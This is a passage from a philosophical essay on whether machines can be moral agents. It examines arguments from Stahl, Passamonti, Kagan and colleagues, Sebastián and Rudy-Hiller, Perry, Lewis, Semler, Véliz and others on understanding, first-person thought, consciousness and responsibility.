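White's theory also doesn't clearly explain why the passer-by should want to help the freezing man. Imagining himself in the man's place gives him a reason to avoid ending up there, and White says the passer-by may learn to count his blessings, but wanting to help is a further step. To explain it, White appeals to Mill's idea that people naturally come to feel the interests of others as their own. That may be true of people, but a machine wouldn't feel this unless its designers or its training had already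 made it care about others. Winfield's team programmed in this concern with one line of code. White thinks a moral agent can't get its morality that way, so he needs a better explanation of where the concern comes from.

### Whether computers grasp what their data mean

In *Information, Ethics, and Computers* (2004), Stahl argued that the computers of the time could not be moral agents because they did not really process information. He defines information as data with meaning, and says that computers process only data. For example, Winfield knows that a danger score of 10 in his robot stands for somebody's death, but the program only compares it with other numbers.

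In Stahl's example, someone pushes an old lady off the pavement into the street. Whether this is wrong depends on whether a reckless skater was about to hit her, whether she had asked for the push, whether a lorry was coming, and countless other facts. No procedure can settle in advance which of them are relevant. Stahl thinks people can tell because they take part in the social life that gives such facts their meaning. He borrows Wittgenstein's idea that a word's meaning lies in how people use it. He suggests that a computer would need a body, emotions and something like a human upbringing to learn meanings this way.

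This is a good objection to robot A. If H had to reach the hole to save somebody trapped in it, A would still get in the way, because its designers had already decided which facts were relevant. But the objection depends on a limitation that another machine might not have. People don't have a procedure for deciding in advance what is relevant either. They learn to recognise it, and Stahl accepts that computers might one day learn this too.

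Stahl proposed to judge computers by the Moral Turing Test, which Colin Allen and colleagues had suggested in 2000. Judges talk about morality with a person and a machine, and the machine counts as a moral agent if the judges can't identify it more often than chance. Stahl did not expect any computer to pass soon. He conceded that a computer that passed the ordinary Turing test, where the conversation can be about anything, would probably pass this one too.

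That prediction was about the computers of 2004. A present-day language model asked about the old lady can bring up the skater, the lorry and much else that might matter. It has no body and no childhood, but Stahl introduced these only as the most likely way to learn what is relevant. If a machine can learn this another way, he needs a further reason to require them, and so does anyone who cites their absence to deny that the model understands what it is talking about. His doubts about the test itself are more persuasive. The test measures how well a machine talks about morality, and he points out that this is weak evidence of how morally it acts.

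### Turing's halting problem

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) claims that explicit ethical machines that infer their moral principles from data face a limit that no improvement in technology could remove. The claim covers machines that use neural networks and any that use methods not yet invented. The argument leaves open whether the limit also applies to machines whose programmers write the principles.

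It relies on Alan Turing's 1936 theorem that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will stop or run for ever on that input. Suppose a program called Checker could do this. Someone could then write another program, Contrary, which reads the text of any program and uses Checker to determine whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. Contrary then does the opposite, running for ever if the program would stop and stopping if it wouldn't. Given its own text, Contrary would stop if and only if it didn't stop. This is a contradiction, so Checker can't exist.

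Passamonti describes a moral decision as a computation in which a machine determines whether an action has a certain moral property, such as being permissible, and whether the action is consistent with all the machine's earlier commitments. The example is a military drone committed to destroying military targets, minimising harm to bystanders and respecting international law. It is on course to strike an airbase when civilians gather there, apparently as human shields. The drone now has to decide again, and if its calculation never finishes, it will strike the base without having decided to. No "Moral Checking Machine" could guarantee in advance that this would never happen. Passamonti holds that a moral agent must always be able to reach a decision in time, and concludes that the drone is not one.

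The argument misapplies the theorem. Turing showed that no single method can determine whether every program will stop, but it is often easy to prove that a particular program will, such as one that counts to ten. The drone's designers could add a timer that calls off the strike if the drone hasn't decided within two seconds. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations each time it turns an input into an output, even if its principles are mysterious. Robot A's calculations also always finished on time, even when it failed to rescue anyone, because its engine simulated a limited number of actions for ten seconds each.

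The drone's three commitments may conflict. If striking the base would break the second and calling off the strike would break the first, neither action is consistent with all three. The drone could detect this instantly but still be unable to choose an action without a way to decide which commitment matters more. Resolving such conflicts is part of Moor's definition of an explicit agent.

Even if the theorem did apply, it would show only that nobody could be certain beforehand that the machine will always reach a decision, not that it ever fails to. Nobody can be certain of this about people either. If a computer could in principle simulate human reasoning, Turing's theorem applies to people as it does to machines. If it couldn't, people may escape the theorem, but they still don't meet Passamonti's standard, because soldiers freeze, drivers panic, and some people put off a hard choice until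 it is too late. Passamonti says that a human operator would always reach a decision, even if only to carry on, but gives no argument for this. If carrying on counts as a decision for a person, Passamonti needs to explain why it doesn't for the drone.

No human decides in every situation and always in time, so Passamonti's standard would rule out everyone. The strong version of reasons-responsiveness has the same fault. A pilot who freezes at the controls may have an excuse for that failure, and we still treat him as a moral agent. Similarly, running out of time once would not by itself disqualify a drone from being a moral agent.

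### Three classes of information processing

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, propose a condition that researchers could measure in brains, computers and cultures of living neurons. The condition applies to agency in general, of which moral agency is one kind. They argue that behaviour alone is a poor guide to agency, because two systems can behave alike but work very differently inside. They instead examine how a system transforms its input, and distinguish three classes.

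A Class I system has no memory and responds to each input in the same direct way. A simple thermostat is an example. A Class II system has an internal state, so its response also depends on earlier inputs, but the rule by which it responds is fixed. In a Class III system, the rule itself changes as a result of what the system has done. Kagan and colleagues write this as

$$R_t = T_t[I_t] + \varepsilon_t, \qquad T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t)$$

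where $I_t$ is the input at time $t$, $R_t$ is the response, $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise, $T_t$ is the current rule and $G$ determines how the rule changes after each response. They think that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are.

They illustrate the classes with computer simulations of a thermostat and two versions of a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it. When they plotted the output against a regularly varying input, the thermostat produced two straight lines, which showed that it had no memory. The ordinary memristor kept tracing the same loop, a sign that it had memory but followed a fixed rule. The other memristor, which they had designed to adjust its own sensitivity, traced a loop that gradually drifted. When they sped up the input, this memristor's sensitivity rose, while the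 ordinary one's soon levelled off. These measurements distinguish the three devices, but the simulations don't test whether Class III has anything to do with agency.

The boundary between the second and third classes also depends on how one describes a system. The ordinary memristor's resistance changes with the current through it, which is its output, so its rule could be said to change as a result of what it does. Kagan and colleagues count the resistance as part of its internal state and say that its rule is fixed. But one could equally count the adaptive memristor's sensitivity as part of its internal state, which would make its rule fixed too. Until there is a principled way to separate the rule from the state, we can't tell from the measurements which systems meet the condition.

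Even if the boundary were clear, meeting the condition would show little about whether a system processes moral information. Robot A predicts how its actions will affect others, but it is not in Class III because its rule never changes. The adaptive memristor is in Class III even though it represents nothing about anyone. Kagan and colleagues would not call it a moral agent, since they offer only a necessary condition. They also think moral status, or mattering for one's own sake, requires conscious agency.

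A moral agent probably does not have to be in Class III at every moment. Someone whose habits and dispositions did not change for an afternoon could still keep a promise that afternoon. The condition is more plausible over a longer period, because we expect moral agents to learn from criticism and from their own mistakes. Robot A could not do this, and it approached its thirty-third attempt to save H and H2 exactly as it had approached its first.

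## A machine that does not know which machine it is

Robot A's program stored separate positions for A and H, and A's wheels carried out whatever action the program chose. Winfield's team had set this up in advance, so A never had to work out which robot it was. People occasionally have to work out which person they are, for example when they catch sight of themselves in a shop window. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller argue that the ability to think of oneself as oneself is the only requirement of responsibility that we can reasonably doubt a machine could meet. They ask what a machine would need to meet the control and epistemic conditions, but don't claim that any existing machine meets them.

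### The conditions a machine could meet

The control condition requires an agent to detect the morally relevant features of a situation and respond to them. Suppose a rescue drone flies over a lake where a woman is drowning. It can respond by dropping a lifebelt or calling for help. Neither the drone nor a person has a dedicated detector for people in need. A person would see the woman waving her arms and hear her shouting, and the drone can detect both.

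Another objection is that the drone's designers are the real source of what it does. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller reply that people may not be the ultimate source of their actions either. They think a weaker kind of independence is enough, and that some artificial systems have it because their designers don't determine everything the systems do.

The epistemic condition requires beliefs, or states that function like them. According to Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller, believing that the woman is drowning involves little more than being able to draw conclusions from this, being disposed to report it sincerely, and letting it guide one's actions. John Searle denied that machines can represent anything in their own right, because he thought genuine representation depends on consciousness. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller prefer theories like Nicholas Shea's, on which an internal state represents something if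 a system uses the link between the two to succeed at a task that evolution or learning has shaped. For example, if a robot learned by trial and error to reach its charger, using an internal state that varies with the charger's distance, that state would represent the distance.

The beliefs must also have the right contents. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller see no difficulty with beliefs about consequences and alternatives, since trading software already predicts the results of buying or selling shares. They think beliefs about moral quality are no harder, because a machine could have a function that classifies an action in given circumstances as "right" or "wrong", and could adjust this function in response to people's corrections.

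This argument is too quick, because Levy's anthropologist could write down such a function for her neighbours' taboos without believing any of its verdicts. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller discuss a similar objection, that machines don't understand what makes wrong actions wrong. They answer that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could hold an intelligible conversation about almost anything. Language models have become much better at this since, but someone can talk well about a rule without seeing any reason to follow it. A better answer would be that a machine can represent the facts that make an act wrong, such as the fact that it will hurt somebody. On one standard view, awareness of those facts is all the moral awareness that blame requires.

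### Marta and the two robots

Finally, the agent must recognise the action as its own. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller imagine a substance that changes the colour of people's noses if they have COVID-19. Marta, who believes that infected people should stay at home, takes the substance, sees no change in the mirror and sets off for the cinema. Her nose has in fact changed colour, but a sudden change in the light in her room misled her. A neighbour then shouts that Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19. Marta hears and believes this, but she doesn't realise that she is the Marta he means. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller argue that she is still not responsible for going out infected, because she lacks the belief she would express by saying "I am going to the cinema with COVID-19".

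Most people who heard their name shouted in the street would at least turn round, and Marta may be to blame if she doesn't bother to check. But if she has good reason to think the neighbour means someone else, perhaps because another Marta lives next door, it seems right to excuse her.

The point of the example goes back to Perry's (1979) *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, in which he describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker each time he went round the counter, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged the sack only when he came to believe what he would express as "I am making a mess".

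Perry argues that no name or description can replace the word "I" in this explanation. The belief that John Perry was making a mess would explain why he stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry. If he had believed he was Charles de Gaulle, he would have stopped on learning that de Gaulle was making a mess. Perry calls "I" an essential indexical, an indexical being a word like "I", "here" or "now" whose reference depends on who is speaking, where and when. "Now" can be essential in the same way. A professor who knows that a meeting starts at noon may sit in his office at noon until he realises that the meeting is starting now.

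Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller take their other example from Lewis's *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979). Lewis imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Lewis thinks each could know all this without knowing which of the two he is.

This was a problem for a theory that Lewis himself had held until recently, on which to believe something is to rule out possible worlds, or complete ways things could be. Someone who learns that a certain glue dissolves in acetone rules out every world where it doesn't. The gods have already ruled out every world but their own, and yet they have something left to learn. Call their world $W$, the god on the tallest mountain $a$ and the other god $b$. When $a$ discovers who he is, the possibilities open to him change like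 this:

$$\{(W,a),\,(W,b)\} \;\longrightarrow\; \{(W,a)\}$$

Both pairs contain the same world, so he has learned nothing about what the world is like. Lewis says he has instead ascribed to himself the property of living on the tallest mountain. Lewis calls such beliefs *de se*, Latin for "about oneself".

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller replace the gods with C3PO and R2D2, the robots from *Star Wars*. C3PO is naming the events around it out loud, and R2D2 is beeping. Both robots know everything about their surroundings, including that C3PO is talking and R2D2 is beeping, but C3PO can't deduce from this that it is C3PO. A machine could therefore know which robot was crushing somebody's foot without knowing that it could stop this by moving its own wheels.

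Lewis suggests that each god may not know which god he is because he sees every part of their world equally well, and so can't tell where he is looking from. A robot with a camera on its head can tell. C3PO could also find out which robot it is by stopping talking and observing which robot fell silent, but only if it registered that it had itself decided to stop. Knowing from a list of facts about the room that C3PO had decided to stop wouldn't be enough, because R2D2 would know that too.

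Lewis makes a similar point about Perry's character Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. Lingens can read his own biography without recognising himself. If he learns from books that Rudolf Lingens is the only person in surroundings like the ones he sees, he can work out who he is, but only because he already has a belief about what he himself is seeing.

So first-person information is harder to replace than information about faces. LH could recognise his girlfriend by a ribbon instead of her face. Perry could have found out about the sugar by looking down, or by having someone point at his cart, but either way he had to come to believe that he himself was making the mess. But Perry and Marta lacked a particular first-person belief only for a time, which at most excuses them. A machine would be exempt for this reason only if it could never form such beliefs about its actions.

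### What first-person thought might depend on

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller think that a person who knew only what C3PO knows could easily tell who she was, because she would also have her conscious experience. They name several philosophers, including François Recanati and Christopher Peacocke, who explain first-person thought by consciousness, though they don't conclude themselves that it requires consciousness. If those philosophers are right, we can't tell whether a machine could be responsible until we know what it takes to be conscious. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller object that consciousness is even more mysterious than what it is supposed to explain. Their objection is a good reason to look for another theory, but it doesn't show that this one is false.

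Sebastián's own theory appeals to self-maintenance. Living things keep themselves alive, for example by finding food and avoiding injury, and he thinks their most basic first-person states get their content from their role in this. On this theory, a machine could be a moral agent only if it could be a self-maintaining system, and Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller see no reason in principle why it couldn't.

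The theory is plausible for simple cases such as hunger, which matters to an animal because its own body needs food. It is less clear why an agent must maintain itself to know what it is doing. Imagine two robots that both check whether their own arm has hit anything. One recharges and repairs itself, and engineers maintain the other. If each knocks over a vase, it is hard to see why only the first could register that it had done so.

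Other philosophers deny that first-person thought is special. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue this in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), and Ofra Magidor calls the opposing view a myth. According to Morgan (2023), they treat examples like Perry's as cases of the more general point that two names for the same thing are not interchangeable when we explain what someone does. A woman who wants Samuel Clemens's autograph may walk past a man she knows only as Mark Twain. On this view, Marta is in much the same position with "Marta" and "I".

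Cappelen and Dever also deny that people need first-person beliefs in order to act. García-Carpintero, in *The philosophical significance of the De Se*, illustrates their view with François, who ducks under a table. The usual explanation is that he thinks "I am about to be shot". Cappelen and Dever say it is enough that he believes François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and has ducking in his "action inventory", the set of actions open to him. On either explanation, something other than belief must connect belief with movement. If Jane and John have the same beliefs but John's arms are paralysed, only Jane will raise her arm.

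García-Carpintero replies that this doesn't explain what happened in the supermarket. The shopper was physically able to look in his cart the whole time, so Cappelen and Dever have to say that looking in the cart entered his inventory at a certain moment, and they don't think much can be said in general about why. García-Carpintero points out that the shopper is aware of what changed, because he consciously realises something. This is a strong reply, but it doesn't show that a machine would need a conscious realisation. He limits his argument to human beings and declines to speculate about what angels or gods would need in order to act.

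The dispute continues. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) maintains that there are, and *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* calls his answer to Cappelen and Dever devastating. Stephan Torre and Clas Weber, in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, also argue that first-person beliefs raise a distinct problem.

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller acknowledge in a footnote that if the sceptics are right, our reluctance to count machines as moral agents is probably unjustified. This concedes too much to the sceptics. Even if Marta's problem is only that she has two names for one person, what she knows about "Marta" doesn't influence where she walks, and she has the same excuse. A machine would need some connection between information about a certain robot and its control over that robot's movements, whether or not we call the connection a special kind of belief.

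### Whether a label for oneself is enough

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller argue that giving each robot a label for itself would not solve the problem, because first-person awareness is not a matter of having a variable, tag or name that belongs only to oneself. They are right if the label is merely unique, since the name "C3PO" belongs only to C3PO and having it didn't solve the robot's problem. But a program can also treat one label differently from all the others, and their examples don't show that this wouldn't be enough.

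In *So You Think You Exist?*, Ismael and Pollock ask, as designers, when a robot would need a word like "I". A program that only plays chess does not need one. A robot with a narrow job could use a description of itself, such as "the first type 17 robot constructed", as long as its designers made sure that its goals and perceptions used it. But if the robot discovered that nothing fitted the description, it would have to give up everything it had learned by looking around. A robot in unpredictable surroundings therefore needs a symbol that stands for the robot without describing it. Ismael and Pollock compare this symbol to the moving pointer on a satellite navigation screen, which shows where the device is simply because the device is there.

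They illustrate how such a symbol works with a robot spread around a room. Its cameras are in the corners of the ceiling, its computer is in a box overhead, and its hands ride on electric carts. The cameras show all the hands from above, but nothing marks any of them as the robot's own. The robot can sense when it is moving a hand, and by comparing this with what the cameras show, it can learn which hands it controls. It can then find out that backing those hands up to a wall socket recharges them. Its symbol for itself connects what it wants, what it is trying to do, what it sees happening and what it remembers doing.

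Robot A had only part of this. Suppose a technician had mixed up the tracking data, so that A's program received H's position as A's. The program would have planned from the wrong place while still sending its commands to A's wheels. It could not have detected the mistake, because it never compared the movements it had commanded with how the two robots actually moved. The robot with the separate hands could detect such a mistake, much as Perry discovered his.

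A symbol with this role would also give Marta what she lacks. If she connected the neighbour's shout with the symbol that guides her own movements, she would see a reason to turn round and go home. Someone who thinks that first-person thought requires consciousness can reply that a machine with such a symbol would only behave as if it knew what it was doing. But then they need to say what else the machine must be able to do, or why it counts as ignorant when it can use the information in every way Marta could.

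Ismael and Pollock would put this differently. They say that their robot would only "c-think", meaning that it would carry out the computations that correspond to thinking. They also argue that its "I" might refer to nothing, and that the same may be true of people. This is awkward for anyone who wants to hold people responsible, since there would be nobody to blame. But their argument relies heavily on where agents take themselves to be. For example, a creature with eyes on long stalks might locate itself at an empty point in front of its head, but it could be wrong about that. Still, they identify a real difficulty, since a symbol can guide behaviour without settling what it refers to. This matters especially for language models, where it is unclear which entity is acting.

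### A concept of self and a sense of ownership

Some philosophers think moral agency requires more than a symbol with the right role. In *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artefacts* (2012), Parthemore and Whitby argue that a moral agent must have an explicit concept of "self-as-myself", meaning a concept of itself as a thinking being with intentions. It must also have a suitable body, belong to a moral community, have a concept of morality, be able to communicate, and be alive, though not necessarily in the biological sense. They don't think any of these requirements is true by definition, but if someone claims that a machine is a moral agent without meeting one of them, they expect that person to explain why.

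Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller argue that moral agency requires a self-concept because we can't hold someone responsible if she doesn't know that she, rather than someone else, acted. This is convincing, but it supports only the modest requirement that Marta fails to meet, which is knowing that she herself acted. A six-year-old can know that he broke a vase without ever having thought of himself as a thinking being. They add that Marta might know that Marta is a thinking being with intentions and still not realise that she is Marta.

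Parthemore and Whitby also say that a moral agent must be able to recognise herself in a mental mirror. Perry had already imagined mirrors at the ends of the supermarket aisle. The shopper sees his reflection, takes it for the messy shopper on the other side of the counter, and keeps chasing that shopper. To recognise himself in the mirror, he would have to think "that's me", which is the kind of thought the mental mirror was supposed to explain.

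Farina (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Systems, Responsibility and Agential Self-Awareness*, agrees with Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller that a responsible agent must be able to represent itself, and argues that it must first have a self to represent. She means a "minimal self", an unreflective sense that one's experiences are one's own. She first says that this need not involve consciousness, but later accepts that a sense of ownership requires the ability to sense, and that whether machines can have it depends on whether they can have phenomenal consciousness. Her requirement therefore belongs with theories that explain first-person thought by consciousness.

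Farina supports this claim with the example of Eva, who throws a cricket ball at a shop window without being aware that she is throwing it. If someone asks Eva why she threw it, she will say that she didn't. Farina thinks a video recording could still establish that Eva was legally responsible. The courts in Kenneth Parks's case would have disagreed, since they acquitted him even though nobody doubted that he had stabbed his mother-in-law. But Farina is surely right that Eva is not morally to blame, unless Eva is to blame for being unaware.

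But the example doesn't show that Eva needs a sense of ownership. She needs to know that she is throwing the ball, and people usually know this by feeling the movement as their own. The robot with the separate hands identifies its own movements by comparing signals, and Ismael and Pollock's account of how it does this doesn't require the signals to feel like anything. Farina also requires Eva to be aware of the throw while it is happening. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller require only that the information be personally available to her, in Levy's sense.

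Farina suggests that engineers might give machines living bodies, because people's sense of ownership is closely tied to having one. She describes a ray-shaped robot that Harvard researchers built in 2016 from rat heart tissue and a gold skeleton, and that swims after a light. In 2021 another team made "xenobots" out of frog skin cells, which swim, respond to light and work together in swarms. Farina leaves it open whether either has a sense of ownership. Their behaviour gives little reason to think so, since sunflowers also follow light. Neither machine would be closer to Marta's missing thought unless it could also register that it was the one that had just swum into something.

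## A robot that has the information but no experience

Suppose engineers built a robot that had the thought Marta lacked. It knows what it is doing, that it is the one doing it, and whom this hurts, and it can use this knowledge to decide what to do next. But it has no experiences, so nothing feels like anything to it. Semler asks her readers to imagine joining a team that is building such a robot, and argues that it could be a moral agent.

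The robot is almost the reverse of Kenneth Parks. Parks was capable of experience, but on the night of the killing his reasoning had no access to what his hands were doing. The robot can access information about its own actions, which Semler thinks any moral agent needs, but it has no phenomenal consciousness and never will. If moral agency requires experience, or information that only experience can supply, the robot is not a moral agent, however well it reasons.

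Semler argues that a being could have the capacities of a moral agent without ever being conscious of anything. This goes further than Nomy Arpaly's claim about Huckleberry Finn, who was conscious of what he was doing.

### Acting for a moral reason

A moral agent has to act, not merely move. On the standard theory, an event is an intentional action if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Semler argues that these mental states don't have to feel like anything. For example, Thea can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without any feeling of wanting it.

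Some philosophers define desire in terms of pleasure. Semler objects that if getting what one wants causes pleasure, the pleasure can't be the desire, because a cause is distinct from its effect. This doesn't refute every such theory. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar 2026) describes one on which wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened. The robot could not have that disposition, but it could have desires on a rival theory, on which wanting something means being disposed to make it happen.

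A moral agent also needs moral concepts, which toddlers don't have yet, though they can act. Semler thinks having a concept is roughly being able to use it accurately and in new combinations, so someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary must also be able to think that cats are cute. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno sets a higher standard. He imagines a blind woman with a device that gives her the frequency of the light coming from anything she touches. She could work out most of what sighted people know about colours, but he thinks she couldn't grasp how colours are connected with moods, because that connection depends on how colours look. He argues that someone without moral emotions has a similarly incomplete grasp of the word "wrong".

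Semler replies that the blind woman can learn that blue calms people, and even why it does. Semler adds that it would be odd to say the woman had no concept of red, and says much the same about pain. A being that knew everything about pain except how it feels would still know that people want it to stop, that causing it is bad, and how it affects what they do. Semler thinks this is enough for the being to work out its obligations.

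Finally, a moral agent has to respond to moral reasons, which Semler divides into three abilities. Suppose Aleks can take a short route home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would injure nobody. He has to notice that the bystander would get hurt, treat this as a reason against the short route, and take the longer one because of it. Aleks would have taken the short route if the bystander had not been there.

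Semler argues that a robot could notice the danger without feeling anything, because it matters only whether an agent gets the information, not how. The robot might recognise pain from activity in someone's brain, or somebody might tell it. LH's use of a ribbon to recognise his girlfriend illustrates the same principle, which seems right. But the principle applies only to noticing, and a psychopath who notices someone's fear may still not treat it as a reason.

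Semler argues that a robot acts for a moral reason when it helps a stranger if it believes that helping is right and wants to do what is right. Nearly everything in this argument depends on that desire, which she says need not come from feelings, since most philosophers accept that people sometimes do the right thing without expecting to enjoy it. She suggests that the robot might have fewer selfish desires than people do, because satisfying them would bring it no pleasure. Her argument shows that the idea of an unfeeling but well-meaning agent is coherent, but it does not explain how engineers could give a machine the desire to do what is right. Semler acknowledges that something else would have to motivate the robot in the way that feelings motivate people.

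### Understanding why an act is wrong

Someone could weigh moral reasons correctly by looking them up in a rulebook, without seeing why any of them mattered. Semler therefore also requires moral understanding, and borrows a test for it from the philosopher Alison Hills. If *p* is a moral claim and *q* is the reason it is true, someone who understands why *p* is true has six abilities.

Suppose the robot is standing on Ruth's foot. Let *p* be the claim that the robot ought to step off, and *q* the claim that it is hurting her and could just as well stand somewhere else. Hills's test also uses a similar pair of claims, *p′* and *q′*. *p′* could be that a rider ought to loosen a strap on his horse, and *q′* that the strap is cutting into the horse and would take only a moment to loosen.

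| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why *p* | Ruth says that it is crushing her toes, and the robot sees why it should move |
| Explain why *p* in one's own words | The robot tells a bystander why it moved |
| Conclude that *p* from *q* | The robot learns that it is hurting Ruth for no good reason, and concludes that it ought to step off |
| Conclude that *p′* from *q′* | The robot learns about the strap, and concludes that the rider ought to loosen it |
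| Given *p*, supply the explanation *q* | Someone tells the robot only that it ought to step off, and it works out why |
| Given *p′*, supply the explanation *q′* | Someone tells the robot only that the rider ought to loosen the strap, and it works out why |

Semler argues that these are all abilities to reason and to apply concepts in new situations, and that none requires feelings. The horse examples are the most demanding, because a rule about feet would not help. An even better test would be a nurse who makes a child cry by vaccinating her. The robot should see that the nurse is also causing pain, but that the explanation in Ruth's case doesn't apply, because the vaccine also protects the child from a disease.

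Passing the test would show that a robot had the relevant information and could connect it, but not that it cared, since Levy's anthropologist could pass it for her neighbours' taboos. The test may also be too strict. Paulina Sliwa objects to accounts like this one on the grounds that people sometimes just know that something is wrong without being able to explain why.

Semler says that nothing that exists has moral understanding but lacks consciousness, and that her argument is therefore partly speculative. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), she also argues that the AI systems of the time had no mental states and so could not even act intentionally. She argues only that a moral agent like her robot is possible.

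### Whether an agent must have felt pain

Carissa Véliz, one of Semler's two thesis supervisors, holds the opposite view. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) adapts a thought experiment about zombies, imaginary creatures that are physically identical to people and behave like them but have no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, betray its friends and apologise, all without feeling anything. Véliz argues that it could not be a moral agent.

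Véliz gives the example of a woman who asks a zombie to step off her foot because it hurts. If the zombie has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason when it moves. She does not require an agent to have felt the same kind of pain, and points out that people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. But an agent needs some sense of what pain and pleasure are like. Sentience gives people what she calls an internal moral lab, in which they imagine hurting someone, flinch, and decide not to. She thinks that a being without feelings can't value anything, and so can't act for moral reasons.

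Semler argues that experience contributes less to moral understanding than it seems to. Having been sad does not make someone understand depression, and a depressed friend might resent being told otherwise. People know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they have no idea what its suffering is like. These examples don't refute Véliz, since everyone in them has felt something. Semler admits this, but asks why a little experience should let someone understand so many experiences that are nothing like it.

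A few people have never felt physical pain because of a rare genetic condition. They can't compare a burn with a stubbed toe from memory, but they can see what other people will do to avoid each. Nobody doubts that they can be moral agents, or that they can step off someone's foot because standing on it hurts that person. Véliz could reply that they have felt grief or nausea. That is true, but it is hard to say what they could learn about a crushed toe from nausea that they couldn't learn by asking.

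If Véliz means that the zombie lacks information, she needs to say what it gets wrong as a result, but by definition it behaves exactly as a person would. Her view is more plausible as a claim about caring. She follows Hume in thinking that beliefs alone move no one to act morally, and she uses psychopaths to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee concern for others. But psychopaths feel pain, so their case does not show that concern depends on sentience. Véliz answers that sentience is necessary but not sufficient, and cites evidence that more callous psychopaths tend to tolerate more pain. This correlation gives little reason to think that a being without any feelings could not care.

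Semler's robot could have a state with the same effects as caring. It would watch for signs that it was hurting someone, give up other goals to avoid doing so, and try to make amends when it failed. Véliz would deny that this state was caring if it didn't feel like anything. She has not shown that morality requires anything the robot couldn't do, but Semler has not shown that the state would be caring either.

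Véliz also fears that if we treat machines as moral agents, the people who design and use them will escape blame. Companies would certainly have a motive to blame their software, but we can blame a machine without excusing the people responsible for it. The risk Véliz describes is a reason to assign blame carefully, but it isn't evidence about whether a machine is a moral agent.

### Deliberation, praise and blame

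Himma, in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, describes a standard view on which moral agents can choose their acts freely and know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong requires understanding moral concepts, grasping basic principles, identifying the facts that make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. Most of these capacities resemble those on Semler's list, and consciousness is not among them. But Himma thinks each one presupposes consciousness, because a being without it could not really deliberate or understand.

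His more distinctive argument is that it is irrational to praise or blame something that isn't conscious, because praise and blame make sense only for beings that can feel such things as pride and shame. Semler accepts that some of our practices would be out of place, since praising a robot to make it happy would be pointless. But she thinks the robot could still deserve the praise.

She seems right to separate what an agent deserves from what a response would achieve. People blame the dead, who can no longer feel shame, although they could when they acted. Blame can also be a demand for an explanation, an apology or compensation. Semler imagines a zombie that has harmed someone, knows that this was wrong, can explain why, and offers to compensate the victim. Punishment is a harder case. Véliz argues that locking a robot in a cell would only look like punishment, since losing freedom is a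 punishment only for someone who values it. The robot might then be morally responsible without being fit for punishment, as Finlay suggested some psychopaths are.

On some theories, however, responsibility depends on emotions. A follower of Strawson might say that a responsible agent must be able to feel guilt and resentment, and that a being that only recognised its own wrongdoing could not fully take part in holding others responsible or being held responsible by them. Semler concedes that her argument won't persuade people who hold such theories, and she leaves that dispute open.

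In "When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing", Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves argue that robots cannot make moral decisions or act for reasons because they lack consciousness. According to *Robot Ethics 2.0*, a review in The Philosophers' Magazine of the book containing the chapter, they infer that an ethics for robots should be consequentialist, judging what robots do only by the results. If a robot's movements are more like a landslide than an action, it is natural to prefer the landslide that kills fewer people, even though many people think it is wrong to kill one person to save five. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves add that it may still be wrong for people to build such robots.

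Semler objects that Jenkins and Purves don't explain why a being without consciousness could not act for reasons. In an earlier paper with Bradley Strawser, they had argued that robots can't make moral judgments because no set of rules fully captures morality. Véliz makes a similar point. A programmer who told a machine never to make anyone cry, as a rough substitute for not making anyone suffer, would have to add an exception for vaccinating children, and then another for the next case. Semler replies that this is a problem with how people program machines, and that a robot need not follow a rulebook. This is a good reply, because a conscious robot that only followed a list of rules would make the same mistakes.

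### Moral agents without minds

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders avoid the question of experience by requiring much less of a moral agent. In a 2004 paper they defended a "mind-less morality". Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, list Floridi and Sanders's three criteria for agency: an agent interacts with its surroundings, can act without constant outside direction, and can change its behaviour as a result of experience. Floridi and Sanders hold an agent morally accountable for any good or evil it is the source of, but they say moral *responsibility* also requires the right mental states.

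A spam filter that learns from its users could meet these criteria. If it deleted a letter from a hospital and the patient missed an operation, the filter would be accountable under the criteria, although it had no information about patients or operations. Winfield's robot A, which did predict harm to others, would not meet them because it never learned from experience. So meeting the criteria does not depend on whether a system can take in moral information.

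Véliz objects that we can't identify something as a moral agent without treating it as responsible. This is partly a dispute about words, because Floridi and Sanders agree that accountability is not responsibility. Their concept may be useful for deciding what to repair or switch off. Semler calls such accounts highly revisionary and tries to show that her robot would meet more traditional standards.

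### Corporations

A company has no experiences of its own, yet many philosophers think companies can be moral agents. Christian List and Philip Pettit set three requirements in their book *Group Agency* (2011). The group must face a morally significant choice, have the understanding and access to evidence it needs to judge its options, and have enough control to choose between them.

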